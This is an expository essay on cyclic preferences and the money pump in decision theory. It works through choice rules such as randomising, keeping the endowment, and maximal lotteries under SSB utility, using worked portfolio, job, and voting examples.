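# Choice rules for intransitive preferences: randomising and keeping the endowed bundle

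## Cyclic preferences and the money pump

Cyclic preferences are strict preferences that form a loop: an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Decision theorists have mostly treated such preferences as irrational, largely for two reasons. First, the agent has no best option to choose, because for each option there is another it prefers. Second, a trader who knows the loop can sell the agent a series of swaps, called a money pump. The agent prefers what it gets in each swap to what it gives up, but it ends up with what it had at the start and less money. Some philosophers and economists reply that the fault may lie in how the agent turns its preferences into choices. They have proposed that it might do better by drawing lots, looking for a mixture of the options that nothing beats, keeping what it already holds, or treating a whole series of offers as a single choice.

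### Preferences, endowments and choice rules

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as an agent's comparative evaluation, which distinguishes it from the impersonal claim that one thing is better than another and from judgements about a single thing, such as "good". An agent who strictly prefers X to Y, written X ≻ Y, is not indifferent between them and does not also prefer Y to X. Weak preference covers both strict preference and indifference.

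Preferences are transitive when an agent who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. Intransitive preferences violate this condition, as when an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z but is indifferent between X and Z. The strongest violation is a loop, in which the agent strictly prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Preferences can also be incomplete, meaning that for some pairs the agent neither prefers one option to the other nor is indifferent between them. Incomplete preferences can produce intransitive choices without a loop.

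An agent's endowed bundle, or endowment, is what it holds before anyone makes it an offer. (Economists say "bundle" because they usually have collections of goods in mind.) A choice rule specifies what the agent takes from each set of options, given its preferences and, under some rules, its endowment or past choices.

### Three portfolios

Suppose an investor can hold one of three portfolios. Portfolio A pays $4m with probability 2/3 and $1m otherwise. Portfolio B pays $3m for certain. Portfolio C pays $5m with probability 1/3 and $2m otherwise. Of any two portfolios, the investor prefers the one that is more likely to pay more. A and C pay out independently, so four combinations of payoffs can occur, with B paying $3m in each.

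| A pays | C pays | Probability | Order, highest payoff first |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4m | $2m | 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 | A, B, C |
| $4m | $5m | 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 | C, A, B |
| $1m | $2m | 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9 | B, C, A |
| $1m | $5m | 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 | C, B, A |

A pays more than B in the first two rows, with probability 4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3. B pays more than C in the first and third rows, also with probability 2/3. C pays more than A in every row except the first, with probability 5/9. So the investor prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The payoffs within each row rank the portfolios without a cycle, and the cycle appears only when the investor compares each pair by adding probabilities across rows.

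All three portfolios have the same average payoff of $3m. For A, the calculation is 2/3 × $4m + 1/3 × $1m = $3m, and for C it is 1/3 × $5m + 2/3 × $2m = $3m. An investor who cared only about averages would be indifferent among the three, so comparing averages does not break the loop.

Rubinstein and Segal (2011), in *On the Likelihood of Cyclic Comparisons*, use the same three lotteries, with each payoff one unit lower and the letters reassigned. They consider a less deliberate chooser, who draws a single sample from each of two lotteries and ranks the two by the draws. Because the chooser makes fresh draws for every pair, the rankings only sometimes form a loop. The loop in the direction given above has probability 2/3 × 2/3 × 5/9 = 20/81, and the reverse loop has probability 1/3 × 1/3 × 4/9 = 4/81, for a total of 8/27. Rubinstein and Segal prove that no three lotteries whose possible payoffs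 are all distinct give a higher total. The investor in the running example compares the probabilities themselves, so this investor's preferences always form a loop.

### The standard pump

Let the investor start with B, and let a trader charge a fee ε for each swap.

| Offer | Gives up | Receives | Chance that the new portfolio pays more | Fees so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | A | 2/3 | ε |
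| 2 | A | C | 5/9 | 2ε |
| 3 | C | B | 2/3 | 3ε |

The investor now holds B again and is 3ε poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle. Nobody deceived the investor. It accepted each swap because it preferred the new portfolio to the old one, even after paying the fee.

The fee in this example can be large. The payoffs in any comparison differ by at least $1m, so a fee below $1m changes none of the probabilities, and fees already paid reduce both sides of each later comparison equally. A trader could charge $900,000 a swap, and the investor, who began with a certain $3m, would finish the first round with a certain $300,000. Most discussions still assume a tiny fee because the argument needs no more. Gustafsson (2022) insists in *Money-Pump Arguments* that paying anything at all for something one could have kept for free signals irrationality.

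An agent with cyclic preferences could avoid the pump by never paying. Gustafsson rules this out with the principle that an agent who strictly prefers X to Y also prefers some slightly worsened version of X to Y. The worsening can be a loss of money or of anything else the agent cares about, and losing money is not irrational for an agent who does not care about it. If the good comes only in whole units that are too large to serve as a small fee, the trader can ask for a small chance of a payment instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences also makes the pump depend on willingness to pay, and lists two conditions. It must be possible to combine the options with a second commodity such as money, and however much the agent has already paid, some further non-zero payment must still be worth making for each preferred swap. An agent who becomes unwilling to pay for swaps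 as its losses grow therefore escapes after a few rounds. The portfolio investor meets both conditions by construction.

The table also assumes that the investor judges each offer as if it were the last. Gustafsson himself finds the standard pump unconvincing for this reason, since an agent who knows the full series in advance can stop partway round the cycle. He therefore turns to pumps designed for agents with foresight.

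### Mr. S. and the department head

The usual source for the argument is *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955). In its example, a department head offers Mr. S. a choice of three jobs: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500, or assistant professor at $6,000. Mr. S. prefers full to associate because the prestige outweighs the small difference in salary, and associate to assistant for the same reason. But he prefers assistant to full because a $1,000 difference outweighs the prestige.

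The department head then offers to move Mr. S. from the assistant post to the associate one for a fee, and Mr. S. pays. He then pays another $25 for the full professorship and is walking off satisfied when the department head calls him back to suggest that Mr. S. would rather have the assistant post, which could also be arranged, "provided ...". The anecdote ends there. The three authors credit Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation with inspiring it.

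The story ends one payment short of a full cycle. This fits Gustafsson's point that it is unclear whether the story was meant to show an agent paying for what it could have kept. It may have been meant only to show that Mr. S. would regret whichever job he took. Gustafsson traces the term "money pump" to a 1965 paper by Edwards, Lindman and Phillips. The underlying idea is older. Frank Ramsey pointed out in the 1920s that a person who breaks certain axioms of probability and preference will buy a bet that loses whatever happens.

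### Two difficulties for a choice rule

Mr. S. has a problem before any money changes hands. Davidson and colleagues take a rational choice to be one that selects an alternative to which the chooser prefers no other. When several options tie for best, any of them will do. Mr. S. has no such alternative, so they conclude that his preferences make a rational choice impossible. Gustafsson states the same idea as the Maximization Rule: an agent may choose X if and only if there is no available Y that it prefers to X. The rule permits none of the three portfolios, because the investor prefers C to A, B to C, and A to B. Rubinstein and Segal describe a chooser in this position as frozen, and suggest that this may lead the person to reconsider and probably drop the preferences that caused it.

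The money pump is a separate difficulty. Each offer involves only two portfolios, and the Maximization Rule gives a clear answer for every such pair. An investor who makes a single, final choice among all three portfolios faces the first difficulty but can't be pumped, while one who is only offered one swap at a time faces only the pump.

A rule can also solve one problem but not the other. Gustafsson considers the Uncovered-Choice Rule, which excludes X only if there is an available Y that the agent prefers both to X and to everything to which it prefers X. The only portfolio the investor prefers to A is C. But the investor prefers A to B and does not prefer C to B, so the rule does not exclude A. The same reasoning keeps B and C, so the investor is no longer frozen and may take any of the three.

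With a small fee ε for each trade, the pump can end in four places: B, A less ε, C less 2ε, and B less 3ε. The rule excludes B less 3ε, because the investor prefers B both to B less 3ε and to everything that B less 3ε is preferred to. But the rule permits a plan to stop at C less 2ε. An investor who carries out the first two steps of that plan meets the third offer with only two end points left, C less 2ε and B less 3ε, and from that pair the rule selects B less 3ε. The investor therefore pays three fees to end up with B, a result the rule had excluded at the outset. Gustafsson makes this argument with his own version of the pump.

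### From preference to choice

The Maximization Rule and the Uncovered-Choice Rule can prescribe different choices from the same preferences. This is possible only if a preference is distinct from the choice it leads to, which not everyone accepts. On the "revealed preference" view, popular among economists, preferences merely represent choice behaviour or dispositions to choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists think a preference is a kind of judgment that explains choices, though the revealed-preference view still has defenders, at least for empirical economics.

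Davidson and colleagues had already given one reason to distinguish preferences from choices. Mr. S. makes his choices at different times, and each might reflect a ranking that was transitive at that moment. If preferences were nothing more than particular choices, no series of choices could prove a ranking of more than two options, so none could prove a cycle. Davidson and colleagues therefore find it more plausible to treat a preference as a disposition that lasts over a period, with choices as evidence for it. If Mr. S. turned out to have changed his mind about two of the jobs along the way, his choices would no longer be evidence of a cycle.

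Preferences alone don't determine choices, so the standard money pump relies on a choice rule as well as a preference loop. The rule is to pay a small fee for any swap to a preferred option, regardless of what one started with or has already paid. An investor with the same loop might instead refuse every offer, toss a coin, or settle on A after considering all three portfolios together, and the trader would then earn less or nothing.

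Gustafsson argues that if agents must revise their cyclic preferences to avoid exploitation, the money-pump argument has succeeded. This argument does not apply to an agent who keeps those preferences and changes only its choice rule. An assumption he calls Decision-Tree Separability is relevant to such an agent. It holds that the rational status of an option depends only on what the agent can still reach. A rule that depends on the original endowment or on past trades violates this assumption, and much of the disagreement over such rules is about whether a rational agent may violate it.

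### Whether a loop can be reasonable

Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, argues that cyclic preferences are not always a mistake. If they were, the sensible advice would be to get rid of them, and a choice rule for them would be of little interest. In his example, Fred is choosing lunch from pizza for $2, spaghetti for $4 and saltimbocca for $6. An extra $2 hardly matters to Fred, so he prefers spaghetti to pizza and saltimbocca to spaghetti. An extra $4 does matter, so he prefers pizza to saltimbocca. Baumann assigns values that make every move in this cycle an improvement. Each step up adds 0.3 for quality and subtracts 0.001 for price, a net gain of 0.299. Going from saltimbocca back to pizza subtracts 0.6 for quality and adds 0.799 for price, a net gain of 0.199.

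Baumann attributes the loop to two features of Fred's preferences. Fred cares about two independent things, taste and money, and his concern for money is non-linear, in that doubling the price difference far more than doubles its weight. Neither feature is odd. Baumann adds that nobody can fault Fred for failing to choose the best lunch, since there isn't one. This is a fair reply to the first difficulty, but it does not by itself answer the money pump, because someone who pays three fees to end up with the pizza he already had could have done better by keeping it.

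Baumann still requires preferences that rest on a single criterion to be transitive. In his view, someone who judges fruit by taste alone is irrational to prefer a banana to an apple, an apple to a peach and a peach to a banana. It is not obvious whether this requirement rules out the portfolio investor's preferences, since the investor cares only about money. Butler and Blavatskyy (2019) offer a defence closer to this case in *The voting paradox … with a single voter?*. In the voting paradox, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A although every voter has a transitive ranking. Butler and Blavatskyy point out that one person who weighs up the attributes of risky options can run into the same paradox, because "more likely to turn out greater" is not always a transitive relation, and they conclude that intransitive choices can be justified. If each ninth of probability in the payoff table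 above counts as one vote, A beats B by six votes to three, B beats C by six to three, and C beats A by five to four.

Cyclic preferences also face an objection that does not rely on the money pump. John Broome holds that transitivity is part of the meaning of "better than", so judgments about which option is better must respect it. Larry Temkin disagrees because different features may matter in different comparisons. Suppose someone compares cars A and B mainly on speed, B and C on safety, and A and C on beauty. There is then no obvious reason for the three judgments to be transitive. Broome replies that if the comparison changes how the agent sees the car, a full description of the option should include that change, and if it leaves the car as it was, the car's desirability should stay the same. Gustafsson observes that this kind of redescription needs a limit, because if options could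 be divided as finely as one liked, any sequence of choices would satisfy transitivity and the requirement would be empty.

Davidson and colleagues allow that Mr. S. may have a good reason for each comparison, but deny that these reasons could justify the whole set, because an important function of a preference ranking is to serve as a basis for rational choice, and his cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences records two replies: people have real preferences about things they cannot choose, such as how a lottery turns out, and indifference also gives no guidance, yet nobody calls it irrational. The 1955 argument also depends on defining a rational choice as the selection of an option to which no other is preferred. If another rule lets an agent choose sensibly from a cycle, the lack of a best option does not rule out a rational choice.

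## Drawing lots among the options

An agent that finds no best option among A, B and C can let chance pick one. The simplest version of this rule gives every option in the cycle the same probability, so the investor would take each portfolio with probability 1/3. Decision theorists call such a choice a mixed strategy, and call taking one option for certain a pure strategy. The rule lets the investor make one final choice among the three portfolios.

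The money pump is harder to deal with. Each of its offers involves only two portfolios, so the rule, read literally, does not apply to them, and the investor would go back to taking whichever portfolio it prefers. To get any protection, the investor has to recognise that the offers belong to a cycle and then decide whether to draw lots afresh at every offer or once for the whole series.

### One toss per offer, or one draw

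Suppose the investor tosses a fair coin at each offer, paying for the swap on heads and refusing on tails. After a refusal, the trader repeats the offer. Over n offers, the investor accepts n/2 swaps and pays nε/2 on average. The chance that the investor has gone all the way round the loop is 12.5% after three offers, about 66% after six and about 98% after twelve. A coin weighted towards refusal would slow the losses further, but the fees still grow without limit if the chance of accepting is fixed above zero.

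Suppose the investor starts with B and, before the first offer, draws once among A, B and C with equal probability. It trades until it holds the portfolio it drew, then refuses all further offers. It pays nothing if it draws B, ε if it draws A (one trade), and 2ε if it draws C (two trades). The average payment is (0 + ε + 2ε)/3 = ε, however long the offers continue.

| Offers made | Fees if it accepts every offer | Average fees with a toss per offer | Average fees with one draw |
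|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2ε | ε | ε |
| 3 | 3ε | 1.5ε | ε |
| 6 | 6ε | 3ε | ε |
| 30 | 30ε | 15ε | ε |

With a fee of $1,000, thirty offers would cost the coin-tosser $15,000 on average and the investor that draws once $1,000.

The single draw also has weaknesses. The route from B to C passes through A, so an investor that draws C is left with A if the trader stops after one offer. If the trader makes the second offer, the investor ends with C less 2ε, although it prefers B, its starting portfolio, to C even before fees. One time in three, the investor therefore pays to reach something it likes less than what it had, though it does not complete a full cycle of the money pump.

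The protection also lasts only as long as the investor sticks to a single draw. Whichever portfolio it holds, the three options are zero, one and two trades away, so each new draw costs another ε on average. If it drew again after every second offer, it would pay an average of ε/2 per offer, the same as the coin-tosser.

### Wanting to trade after the draw

Sticking to the draw is the difficult part, because whatever the draw produces, the trader can offer something the investor would rather have.

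In *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, Zollman (2020) finds a related problem in nearly every attempt to justify choosing at random. The problem arises when an agent strictly prefers a mixture to one of its parts. Agents who maximise expected utility avoid it because they value a mixture at the weighted average of the values of its parts. They are therefore willing to mix only options they value equally, and they cannot regret the result.

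In one of Zollman's cases, a traveller must choose between a short trip, which is better for his family life, and a long one, which is better for his career. He cannot settle how much weight to give family and career, so he scores each action by its worst value over all possible weightings. Each trip scores 0, because one weighting gives all the weight to the consideration that the trip neglects. Tossing a fair coin to choose the trip has a value of 0.5 under every weighting, so he prefers the toss to either trip. Once he sees how the coin landed, his score returns to 0, so he wishes he had not looked and would prefer to toss again.

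*Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences* (Dekel, Safra and Segal, 1991) describes an agent that prefers X to Y but prefers a fair coin toss between them to either. If the coin selects Y, the agent will not want to carry it out. If the coin selects X, there is no other fixed option the agent would prefer. With cyclic preferences, the agent would prefer another option whichever one was drawn.

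### Making the draw binding

One reply is that the agent should treat the draw as final. The investor could instruct a broker to draw a portfolio, buy it and ignore all later orders. This would stop the pump, but only because the broker would ignore later orders. The draw would only settle which portfolio the broker should hold. An instruction to keep B would work just as well and would cost nothing, whereas the draw costs ε on average.

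A gentler device is to hide the result of the draw from the agent. Zollman notes that an agent who prefers a mixture would want a friend to toss the coin and keep the result secret. An investor that does not know which portfolio it holds cannot look for one it prefers to that particular portfolio. It can still compare the undisclosed draw with a portfolio it knows, and it may prefer the known one. Whether it does depends on the probabilities in the draw, and unequal probabilities can work better than equal ones.

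Without a broker or a discreet friend, the investor must rely on its own resolve to abide by the draw. Dekel and colleagues make the equivalent point about games, that unless players can commit to a mixed strategy, each must be willing to play any action the strategy might select. An investor that holds A and refuses C because of an earlier draw also violates Decision-Tree Separability, since its choice depends on something other than the options still available to it. Relying on resolve therefore requires a defence of resolute choice, which raises questions well beyond drawing lots.

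### Whether a fair draw changes the outcome

Another reply is that the agent no longer has the same reason to trade, because it values a portfolio that came from a fair draw more than the same portfolio taken by choice. This is plausible when other people are involved. Zollman considers a father who can attend either his daughter's softball game or his son's concert. Tossing a coin gives the children equal chances, which choosing directly cannot do. But the child who loses can ask for another toss to make the chances equal again. The father can refuse only if he values having already given them an equal chance.

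The description of the outcome could include that value, so that "the concert after a fair toss" differs from "the concert by choice". Zollman discusses this move for a traveller who simply enjoys tossing coins. The traveller's four possible outcomes become eight, because she can reach each one with or without the coin. The drawback is that the coin then gives her access to new options instead of mixing the original ones.

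The drawback is more serious for cyclic preferences. If the agent prefers "A after a fair draw" to "C by trade", and does the same for the other portfolios, it has no wish to trade and would already stop under the ordinary rule of taking what one prefers. The reply therefore removes the cycle that the new rule was supposed to handle. The reply also needs some limit on redescription, as Gustafsson's objection to Broome showed, and it does not fit the portfolio investor, which cares only about money and has nobody to treat fairly.

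### Counting the risk already borne

In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) offers a defence that does not depend on fairness. As Dekel and colleagues describe it, the agent should derive its preferences after the draw from those it had before, taking account of the risk it has already borne. Its choices before and after the draw then agree.

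An agent might prefer a half-and-half mixture of X and Y to any other mixture of the two. If it tosses a coin and gets X, it may consider tossing again. An agent that considers only the outcomes still possible prefers a new toss to X. An agent that also counts the Y it could have got from the first toss evaluates the whole plan. Tossing again after getting X would make the overall probabilities 1/4 for X and 3/4 for Y. The agent likes this less than the original half-and-half mixture, so it keeps X.

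Dekel and colleagues represent preferences by assigning each lottery a number, which makes the preferences transitive. No such numbers exist for the investor, so it has to compare plans two at a time. Suppose it has drawn B and the trader offers A for ε. If it plans to refuse, it gets A, B or C with probability 1/3 each. If it plans to accept whenever it draws B, it gets A with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3. If the investor treats the two plans as independent gambles, accepting pays more with probability 34/81, refusing pays more with probability 32/81, and they tie with probability 15/81. The fees do not affect this comparison, since A costs one fee and C two fees under both plans.

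So the investor still wants to trade, even after counting the risk it has borne. Comparing the plans draw by draw gives the same answer, because they differ only when the investor draws B, and A then pays more than B with probability 2/3. Machina's argument can justify a draw only if the agent would not have preferred different odds from the start, and this investor would have preferred a higher chance of A and a lower chance of B.

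Dekel and colleagues show by example that Machina's approach also conflicts with backward induction, in which the agent works out what it would choose at the last step and then reasons back to the present. Such reasoning considers only what can still happen at each step. They contrast Machina's approach with that of Karni and Safra, who apply the same preferences before and after the draw. Karni and Safra's approach avoids looking back, but it needs restrictions on the preferences or the available strategies to stop the agent from abandoning its plan.

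### Looking for a better procedure

The agent might grant that it prefers another portfolio to the one it drew, and ask what procedure it should follow instead. Drawing again is no improvement, because it gives the same chances of A, B and C and costs another ε on average.

Drawing once and then always making one more swap does not help either. Under this policy, the investor swaps B for A, A for C, and C for B. Each swap looks like an improvement when the investor makes it, and the new portfolio pays more than the drawn one with probability (2/3 + 5/9 + 2/3)/3 = 17/27. But the investor still ends up holding each portfolio with probability 1/3, as in the original lottery, and now pays more for it, 2ε on average.

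This is a good reply to the claim that the investor should always trade after the draw. It does not cover selective policies, such as accepting A after a draw of B and otherwise keeping what was drawn, the plan that beat the original draw by 34 to 32. The investor could also have kept B from the beginning and paid nothing. Even where a policy of trading is wasteful, an investor that holds A and faces one last offer of C is deciding about a single trade. The reply works only if rationality applies to the policy and can overrule the preference about that trade, an assumption the binding draw also needed.

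### Deliberate draws and noisy choices

In the rules so far, the agent randomises on purpose. Zollman defines a mixed strategy as one in which the agent chooses to be less certain of its own action than it could be. Someone who has not yet decided what to order for lunch tomorrow is also uncertain, but she has not chosen a mixed strategy, because she is still deliberating. A person's choices can also vary without any plan to randomise, because their judgments are noisy.

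Rubinstein and Segal study procedures of the second kind. One is the sampling chooser, which forms a cycle with probability at most 8/27. In another, due to Block and Marschak, the chooser has several complete rankings in mind and picks one at random for each comparison. Suppose the rankings are A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, each with probability 1/3. Each comparison then follows the loop (A over B, B over C, C over A) with probability 2/3, and the three comparisons form a cycle, in either direction, with probability 8/27 + 1/27 = 1/3. Rubinstein and Segal prove that no other probabilities give a higher figure.

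The chooser cycles because it picks a new ranking for every pair. If it kept one ranking, it would never cycle. In the money pump, an investor that kept B-C-A would refuse every offer, one that kept A-B-C would pay ε for A and stop, and one that kept C-A-B would pay 2ε for C and stop. The single draw among portfolios gives the same three results.

Memory has a similar effect on the sampling chooser. In another of Rubinstein and Segal's procedures, the chooser remembers the value it drew in the previous comparison but forgets the one before that. The greatest possible chance of a cycle falls to 1/4. In the running example, the chance of a cycle falls from 8/27 to 4/27 if the chooser begins with A and B and then moves on to C. If it begins with B and C and then moves on to A, the chance is zero, because the only portfolio it has to sample twice is B, which always pays $3m.

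A helpful outsider who controls the order of comparisons can therefore reduce cycles. Rubinstein and Segal show that, for three lotteries with two possible payoffs each, the outsider can hold the chance of a cycle to 1/16, and can eliminate cycles by waiting to see the first pair of draws before choosing the next comparison. With up to three payoffs each, their numerical results give limits of about 0.091 without waiting and 1/32 with waiting. With many options, however, the sampling procedure can make a cycle almost certain.

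A low rate of cycles is therefore weak evidence of transitive preferences. In an earlier draft, Rubinstein and Segal imagine an experiment with ten sets of three lotteries, in which 73% of subjects show no cycle, 23% show one, 3% show two and 1% show three. The experimenter concludes that people have transitive preferences and make a mistake in 3% of their choices. But the same results could come from people who sample at random and remember only their last draw, if the experimenter has arranged the order of the questions. Such people would have no stable ranking, so Rubinstein and Segal warn against inferring one from their choices and using it to judge their welfare.

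In *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability*, Fosgerau and Rehbeck (2023) conclude more generally that, under certain assumptions, a model with transitive values can reproduce any pattern of choice frequencies that comes from nontransitive preferences. They assume that people choose each option in proportion to the strength of their preference for it, and that, roughly, an option gains probability when it improves. In the transitive model, the person picks probabilities p to maximise the average value of the options minus a cost C(p). Some versions of the cost represent a liking for randomisation, and others can represent random shocks to the values. Frequencies alone therefore cannot show whether a person has cyclic preferences, and they may not show whether the person randomises on purpose. Fosgerau and Rehbeck suggest adding other evidence, such as decision times or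 brain imaging.

Rubinstein and Segal's limits on cycles concern indecision, and a patient trader could still exploit a sampling chooser whose cycles were rare. Starting from B, the chooser accepts the three swaps with probabilities 2/3, 5/9 and 2/3, so a full loop takes 3/2 + 9/5 + 3/2 = 4.8 offers on average. It pays three fees of ε per loop, or 0.625ε per offer, which is more than the coin-tosser pays.

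## The lottery that no other option beats

The investor prefers A to an equal draw among the three portfolios, because the draw pays more than a separate holding of A with probability 10/27 and less with probability 12/27. But the investor also prefers C to A. A draw need not give every portfolio the same chance, however, and with the right odds the investor prefers no single portfolio or other mix to it. Decision theorists call such a mix a maximal lottery, and an agent with cyclic preferences could make it a rule to choose one.

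### SSB utility

To work out the odds, we need to know how strongly the agent prefers one option to another and how its preferences extend from options to mixes. Expected utility can't provide this when preferences form a loop, because it ranks options by giving each a single number. Fishburn's *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory* (1988) develops an alternative, skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility, which Kreweras had discussed in 1961. SSB utility assigns a number φ(x,y) to each pair of options, which is positive when the agent prefers x to y, negative when it prefers y to x, and zero when it is indifferent.

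Skew-symmetry means that φ(x,y) = −φ(y,x), so every option scores zero against itself. Bilinearity means that φ extends to mixes by averaging. If a mix p gives option x the probability p(x), and a mix q gives option y the probability q(y), then

φ(p,q) = Σ p(x) q(y) φ(x,y),

where the sum runs over all pairs of options. The agent prefers p to q when the result is positive.

For the investor, φ(X,Y) can be the probability that X pays more minus the probability that Y pays more. The table gives φ with the row option as X and the column option as Y.

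| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1/3 | −1/9 |
| B | −1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| C | 1/9 | −1/3 | 0 |

Averaging these numbers applies the investor's rule to mixes of portfolios. A mix is also a gamble on money, and for two independent gambles the average equals the chance that the first pays more minus the chance that the second does. For A against the equal draw, the average is 1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × (−1/9) = 2/27, because A pays more with probability 12/27 and the draw pays more with probability 10/27.

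Expected utility is the special case in which φ(x,y) = u(x) − u(y) for some ordinary utility function u. Then φ(A,B) + φ(B,C) + φ(C,A) = 0, because each option's utility appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The three terms can't all be positive, so the preferences can't form a loop. For the investor, the three terms add up to 7/9.

Multiplying every φ by the same positive number does not change the preferences, so only the ratios matter, and choices between mixes reveal them. The investor is indifferent between B and an even mix of A and C, so φ(A,B) equals φ(B,C). The investor is also indifferent between C and a mix of three parts A to one part B, so φ(B,C) is three times φ(C,A). Fishburn cautions that such ratios come from attitudes to gambles and need not measure how strongly the agent feels about the options themselves.

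Not every agent has an SSB utility. Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, prove that an agent has one exactly when its preferences over mixes meet three conditions:

- Continuity: a small enough change in the odds never overturns a strict preference.
- Convexity: if the agent prefers both q and r to p, it prefers every mix of q and r to p, and the same holds with "prefers" replaced by "likes less", "likes at least as much" or "likes at most as much".
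- Symmetry: if q is as good as an even mix of p and r, then certain indifferences between mixes of the three must survive when p and r change places.

Symmetry is the least obvious of these, and Fishburn gives a case in which a sensible person might violate it. The person is indifferent between $0 and an even chance of winning $2,000 or losing $1,000. He is also indifferent between a 50% chance of winning $2,000, with nothing otherwise, and an 80% chance of winning $2,000 with a 20% chance of losing $1,000. Symmetry then requires him to be indifferent between a 50% chance of losing $1,000, with nothing otherwise, and an 80% chance of losing $1,000 with a 20% chance of winning $2,000. Fishburn thinks he could reasonably be indifferent when the chances in that last gamble are 70% and 30% instead. But the objection does not affect a loop of three options, because Fishburn's versions of the first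 two conditions already imply symmetry there.

### Finding the odds

Let φ(A,B) = a, φ(B,C) = b and φ(C,A) = c, all positive, and let a mix m give A, B and C the probabilities x, y and z. The three options score as follows against the mix:

- φ(A,m) = ay − cz
- φ(B,m) = bz − ax
- φ(C,m) = cx − by

If m is maximal, none of these three scores can be positive. Conversely, if none is positive, m is maximal, because the score of any other mix against m is an average of the three.

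None of the probabilities can be zero. If x were zero, for example, the second line would force z to be zero and the first line would then do the same to y. The average of the three scores, weighted by x, y and z, is φ(m,m), which is zero. Three numbers that are never positive can have a weighted average of zero, with positive weights, only if each of them is zero. So ay = cz, bz = ax and cx = by, which gives x : y : z = b : c : a. The probabilities in the maximal lottery are therefore

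- A: b/(a + b + c)
- B: c/(a + b + c)
- C: a/(a + b + c)

In the maximal lottery, each option's probability is proportional to the strength of the preference between the other two. An equal draw is maximal only when the three preferences are equally strong. Fishburn derives the same formula geometrically, representing the lottery as the point where the agent's indifference lines cross inside a triangle with the three options at its corners.

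For the portfolios, a = b = 1/3 and c = 1/9, so the investor should take A with probability 3/7, B with probability 1/7 and C with probability 3/7. Given the portfolios' own payoffs, this gamble pays $5m with probability 1/7, $4m with 2/7, $3m with 1/7, $2m with 2/7 and $1m with 1/7. A direct count confirms that the investor prefers no portfolio to this gamble.

| Portfolio | Pays more than the mix | Pays less than the mix | Pays the same |
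|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8/21 | 8/21 | 5/21 |
| B | 9/21 | 9/21 | 3/21 |
| C | 8/21 | 8/21 | 5/21 |

The investor does not prefer the mix to any of the portfolios either. In a loop of three, the agent is indifferent between the maximal lottery and every other mix. Fishburn points out that the maximal lottery is therefore also a minimal lottery, meaning that the agent likes no other mix less.

### Two more examples

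Fishburn imagines an employee who wants the largest possible raise but whose preferences over risky raises form a loop. Each gamble gives her either a stated raise or no raise. She prefers a 90% chance of a 6% raise to a 72% chance of an 8% raise, and the 72% chance of 8% to a 61% chance of 10%. But she prefers the 61% chance of 10% to the 90% chance of 6%, because the extra 4 percentage points are enough to justify the greater risk.

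Fishburn makes φ for two certain raises depend only on the gap between them. For gaps of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 percentage points, φ is 1.2, 3, 6, 8 and 9.8. Averaging over the possible results gives a = 0.1584, b = 0.04552 and c = 0.1388 for the three preferences in the loop. Under the formula, her maximal lottery picks the gamble on a 6% raise with a probability of about 13.3%, the gamble on 8% with 40.5% and the gamble on 10% with 46.2%. The safest gamble has the lowest probability because her preference between the other two is the weakest.

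The formula also applies to groups whose majority preferences form a loop. In Brandl and Brandt's example, 100 delegates must divide a budget among education, transport, health and the military, and four parties each propose a division. The delegates prefer proposal A to B by a margin of 40 votes, B to C by 10, and C to A by 10. With a = 40, b = 10 and c = 10, the formula gives 1/6 to A, 1/6 to B and 2/3 to C, as Brandl and Brandt report.

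The fourth proposal, D, loses to A and to C by 80 votes each but beats B by 10. Against the mix, D scores 1/6 × (−80) + 1/6 × 10 + 2/3 × (−80) = −65, so it receives no weight. This maximal lottery therefore beats D rather than tying with it, which is possible because D is outside the loop. The mix assigns 25% of the budget to education, 26.7% to transport, 30% to health and 18.3% to the military.

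### Why such a lottery always exists

The three-option formula is a special case of a much more general result. Brandl and Brandt credit Hugo Sonnenschein with proving in 1971 that an agent with continuous and convex preferences always has at least one option to which it prefers no other, provided that the set of options is non-empty and bounded, includes its own edges, and contains every mix of any two of its members. Sonnenschein did not assume transitivity, and he needed only parts of the continuity and convexity conditions.

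The triangle shows roughly why this works. At corner A the investor would like to move towards C, at C towards B, and at B towards A, so the direction of improvement turns around the edge. If preferences change gradually from one mix to the next, there must be a mix inside the triangle from which no move is an improvement, whereas each of the three corners can be improved on.

For SSB utility, there is a shorter proof that uses the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann published in 1928. It uses a game in which two players each name a lottery, p and q, and the second player pays the first φ(p,q). By the theorem, there is a value v such that the first player can guarantee at least v and the second can avoid paying more than v. Skew-symmetry makes the game the same for both players, so v = −v, which means v is zero. The first player therefore has a lottery p with φ(p,q) ≥ 0 for every q, and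 this is a maximal lottery. The game is used only to prove that the lottery exists, and the agent has no actual opponent. Linear programming can find a maximal lottery even when there are many options. *Continuous SSB representation of preferences* (Pištěk, 2018) extends the existence result to infinitely many basic options.

This deals with the first difficulty on Davidson and colleagues' own terms. If Mr. S. can choose among lotteries over the three jobs, and his preferences over lotteries are continuous and convex, he has an option to which he prefers no other. He can keep both his preference loop and the Maximization Rule, but he has to accept a lottery as an answer to which job he wants.

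### Consistency across sets of options

A choice can be unbeaten within one set of options and still be inconsistent with the agent's choices from other sets. Brandl and Brandt test for consistency with two standard conditions, which they adapt from Amartya Sen. Contraction requires that an option chosen from a set is also chosen from any subset that contains it. Expansion requires that an option chosen from each of two sets is also chosen from the two sets combined.

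With only A, B and C to choose from, the investor can't pass the contraction test. If it chose A from all three, the test would require it to choose A from A and C, but it prefers C to A. Choosing B or C leads to the same problem with another pair.

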